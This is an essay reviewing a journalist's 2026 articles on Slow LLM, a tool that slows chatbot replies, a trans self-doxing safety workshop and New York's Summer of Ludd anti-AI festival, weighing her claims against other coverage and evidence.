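In March 2026, Rose covered Slow LLM, a deliberately annoying tool that makes AI chatbots seem slow. According to 404 Media's *This Web Tool Sabotages AI Chatbots By Making Them Really, Really Slow*, the artist Sam Lavigne made it after noticing how much his students and acquaintances relied on chatbots for basic tasks. Web pages use a function called Fetch to request data and receive the reply. On chatbot sites, Lavigne's code replaces Fetch with a version that releases the reply very slowly, even though the chatbot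 is running normally. The browser extension affects Claude and ChatGPT. A second version uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to find websites, to slow chatbots for everybody on a home, school or office network.

Lavigne believes that difficulty is part of learning and that people who hand over hard tasks lose skills they already had. In the article, he bases this on what he has seen around him. He also told Rose, unprompted, that he had used Claude to write some of the code, until the extension began to work and he had to finish without Claude. In Tom's Guide's *Not ready to QuitGPT?*, the reviewer tested the extension, gave up on the chatbot and went back to Google. That is a success if the aim is to make people use chatbots less, but the reviewer still took the question to another company's service.

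Rose is less critical of the network version than her earlier work would suggest. She presents it as a way to discourage "friends, family, and even complete strangers", and Lavigne joked about trying it on people who had not been told. A student or office worker whose chatbot slows down for no visible reason has not consented, just as the students made to use Proctorio had not, and does not know there is anyone to complain to. The stakes are far lower than in an exam, and Lavigne had not heard of anyone using the tool on a school or work network.

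For her next report, *A 'Self-Doxing' Rave Helps Trans People Stay Safe Online*, published by 404 Media, Rose went to a party in Queens on March 31, 2026, the Trans Day of Visibility. Trans people there learned to limit what others could find out about them online. Doxing is the practice of publishing someone's private information to expose them to harassment. Between DJ sets, guests searched for themselves as a hostile stranger would, looking for leaked passwords, old addresses, photographs and deadnames, the names that some trans people used before transition. Then they asked the sites to delete what they had found or signed up for services that send such requests for a fee.

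Imani Thompson, a digital security trainer, had begun holding free workshops in Brooklyn's queer bars a year earlier, after seeing how the first months of Trump's second term had shaken her friends. State laws had since increased the risks for trans people. Kansas had made it a crime for trans people to use bathrooms that match their gender and offered a reward to anyone "aggrieved" by meeting them there. Idaho's legislature had passed a bill that would imprison repeat offenders for up to five years.

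The Kansas law makes Rose's 2019 fear about bathrooms more likely to come true, though with a passer-by rather than software judging who is a man or a woman. A face search on a site such as PimEyes, which the guests used on themselves, could then reveal that person's name.

The workshop can reduce this risk but not remove it. Deleting a page doesn't erase copies that people have already saved, and no deletion service can change a state's driver's license records. Thompson's most useful warning was that trans people who need money for rent often post their name, face, location and immigration status with the request, and friends keep sharing it for months. She advises taking such posts down once the need is met and making payment histories private. Her warning also complicates Rose's essay on posting, which presented neighbors helping one another as the alternative to social media, because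 many of the people Thompson works with get help by first posting online.

### The Summer of Ludd

In July 2026, Rose found a group trying to do without such posts. *Being a Luddite Is Fun Again*, the latest of her nine articles for 404 Media, is about the Summer of Ludd, a week of free events in New York. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and the organizers, who stay anonymous, use the name for their resistance to large technology companies. They advertised with posters, paper guides in bookshops and a telephone number that gave the day's program. The events included a phone-free rave, a workshop on flirting offline and a lesson in internet piracy. The organizers' spokesman was a puppet made of garbage from the Gowanus Canal. Journalists had to sign a paper scroll promising not to turn anything they recorded into short videos.

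Over the Fourth of July weekend, Rose joined about a hundred people in homemade gnome hats marching to Washington Square Park to put OpenAI and Sam Altman on trial. Witnesses accused the company of training its models on artists' work, causing delusions in users and worsening the climate crisis. The crowd found Altman guilty and stamped on a giant cardboard phone labeled "ChatGPT". The event's cheerfulness impressed Rose. Nobody scolded onlookers about their screen time. The organizers wanted to show by example that people can meet and enjoy themselves without the platforms. One organizer, Bucky, argued that crowds filled Cairo's Tahrir Square during the Arab Spring because a million people lived within ten miles of it, not because of Twitter.

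On her way home from the puppet's press conference, Rose saw a subway advertisement for Back Market, which sells second-hand electronics. It showed a pink Game Boy with the slogan "AB > AI", and somebody had drawn a heart beside it. She posted a photograph on Bluesky, commenting that hatred of AI had become common enough to attract advertisers, and woke to thousands of responses. She then began to worry about whether the new Luddite movement could avoid becoming a fashion for flip phones and old iPods, because companies have often turned protest movements into styles they can sell.

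The organizers try to protect their events by keeping them free and too unpredictable for anyone to package. This does more to protect the events than to stop companies from using the dislike of AI behind them. Back Market needed no permission from the Luddites to use that dislike in an advertisement, and Rose, who admits she took the picture of it "almost reflexively", gave the ad a large free audience. The ad is evidence that one company expected the slogan to appeal to New Yorkers. The response on Bluesky is weaker evidence of public feeling, since Rose's followers there probably share many of her views.

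A reporter for The Free Press who went to the festival's Luddite Conference at The New School, a university in Manhattan, was less impressed. The reporter had to register online, and found people in the lobby leaning against the wall and looking at their phones. The people there agreed that something should be done about technology, but "nobody seemed exactly sure what exactly that something should be". The online registration contradicts Rose's statement that the organizers ran the festival entirely without technology platforms, at least for that event. The phones in the lobby matter less, because a movement for people who want to cut down will attract some who haven't managed it yet. The Free Press cites a study in which 46 percent of Americans called themselves addicted to their phones. Vagueness is the more serious complaint, because a week of good parties can show people that they are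 able to put their phones away but has no obvious way to change what OpenAI does.

Rose sees the festival as part of a wider revolt against companies that "force-feed us annoying AI features that nobody wants". Taken literally, "nobody wants" is wrong, as her own reporting shows. Lavigne built Slow LLM because the people around him were using chatbots so much, and the K-pop fans went looking for video generators. Hundreds of millions of people also use ChatGPT, which they have to open themselves. Rose has a stronger case about public opinion. In the K-pop article she writes, without naming a poll, that polls consistently find most young Americans very negative about AI, and more so as schools and employers press them to use it. People can dislike a technology and still use it because a teacher expects it or because it saves them time.

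Her complaint that AI is forced on people is harder to test with usage figures. When a company builds AI into a search page or a phone, everyone who opens either one may count as an AI user, including people who don't want it. A better measure would be how many people keep a feature on when they can easily turn it off, as DuckDuckGo's users can with AI images.
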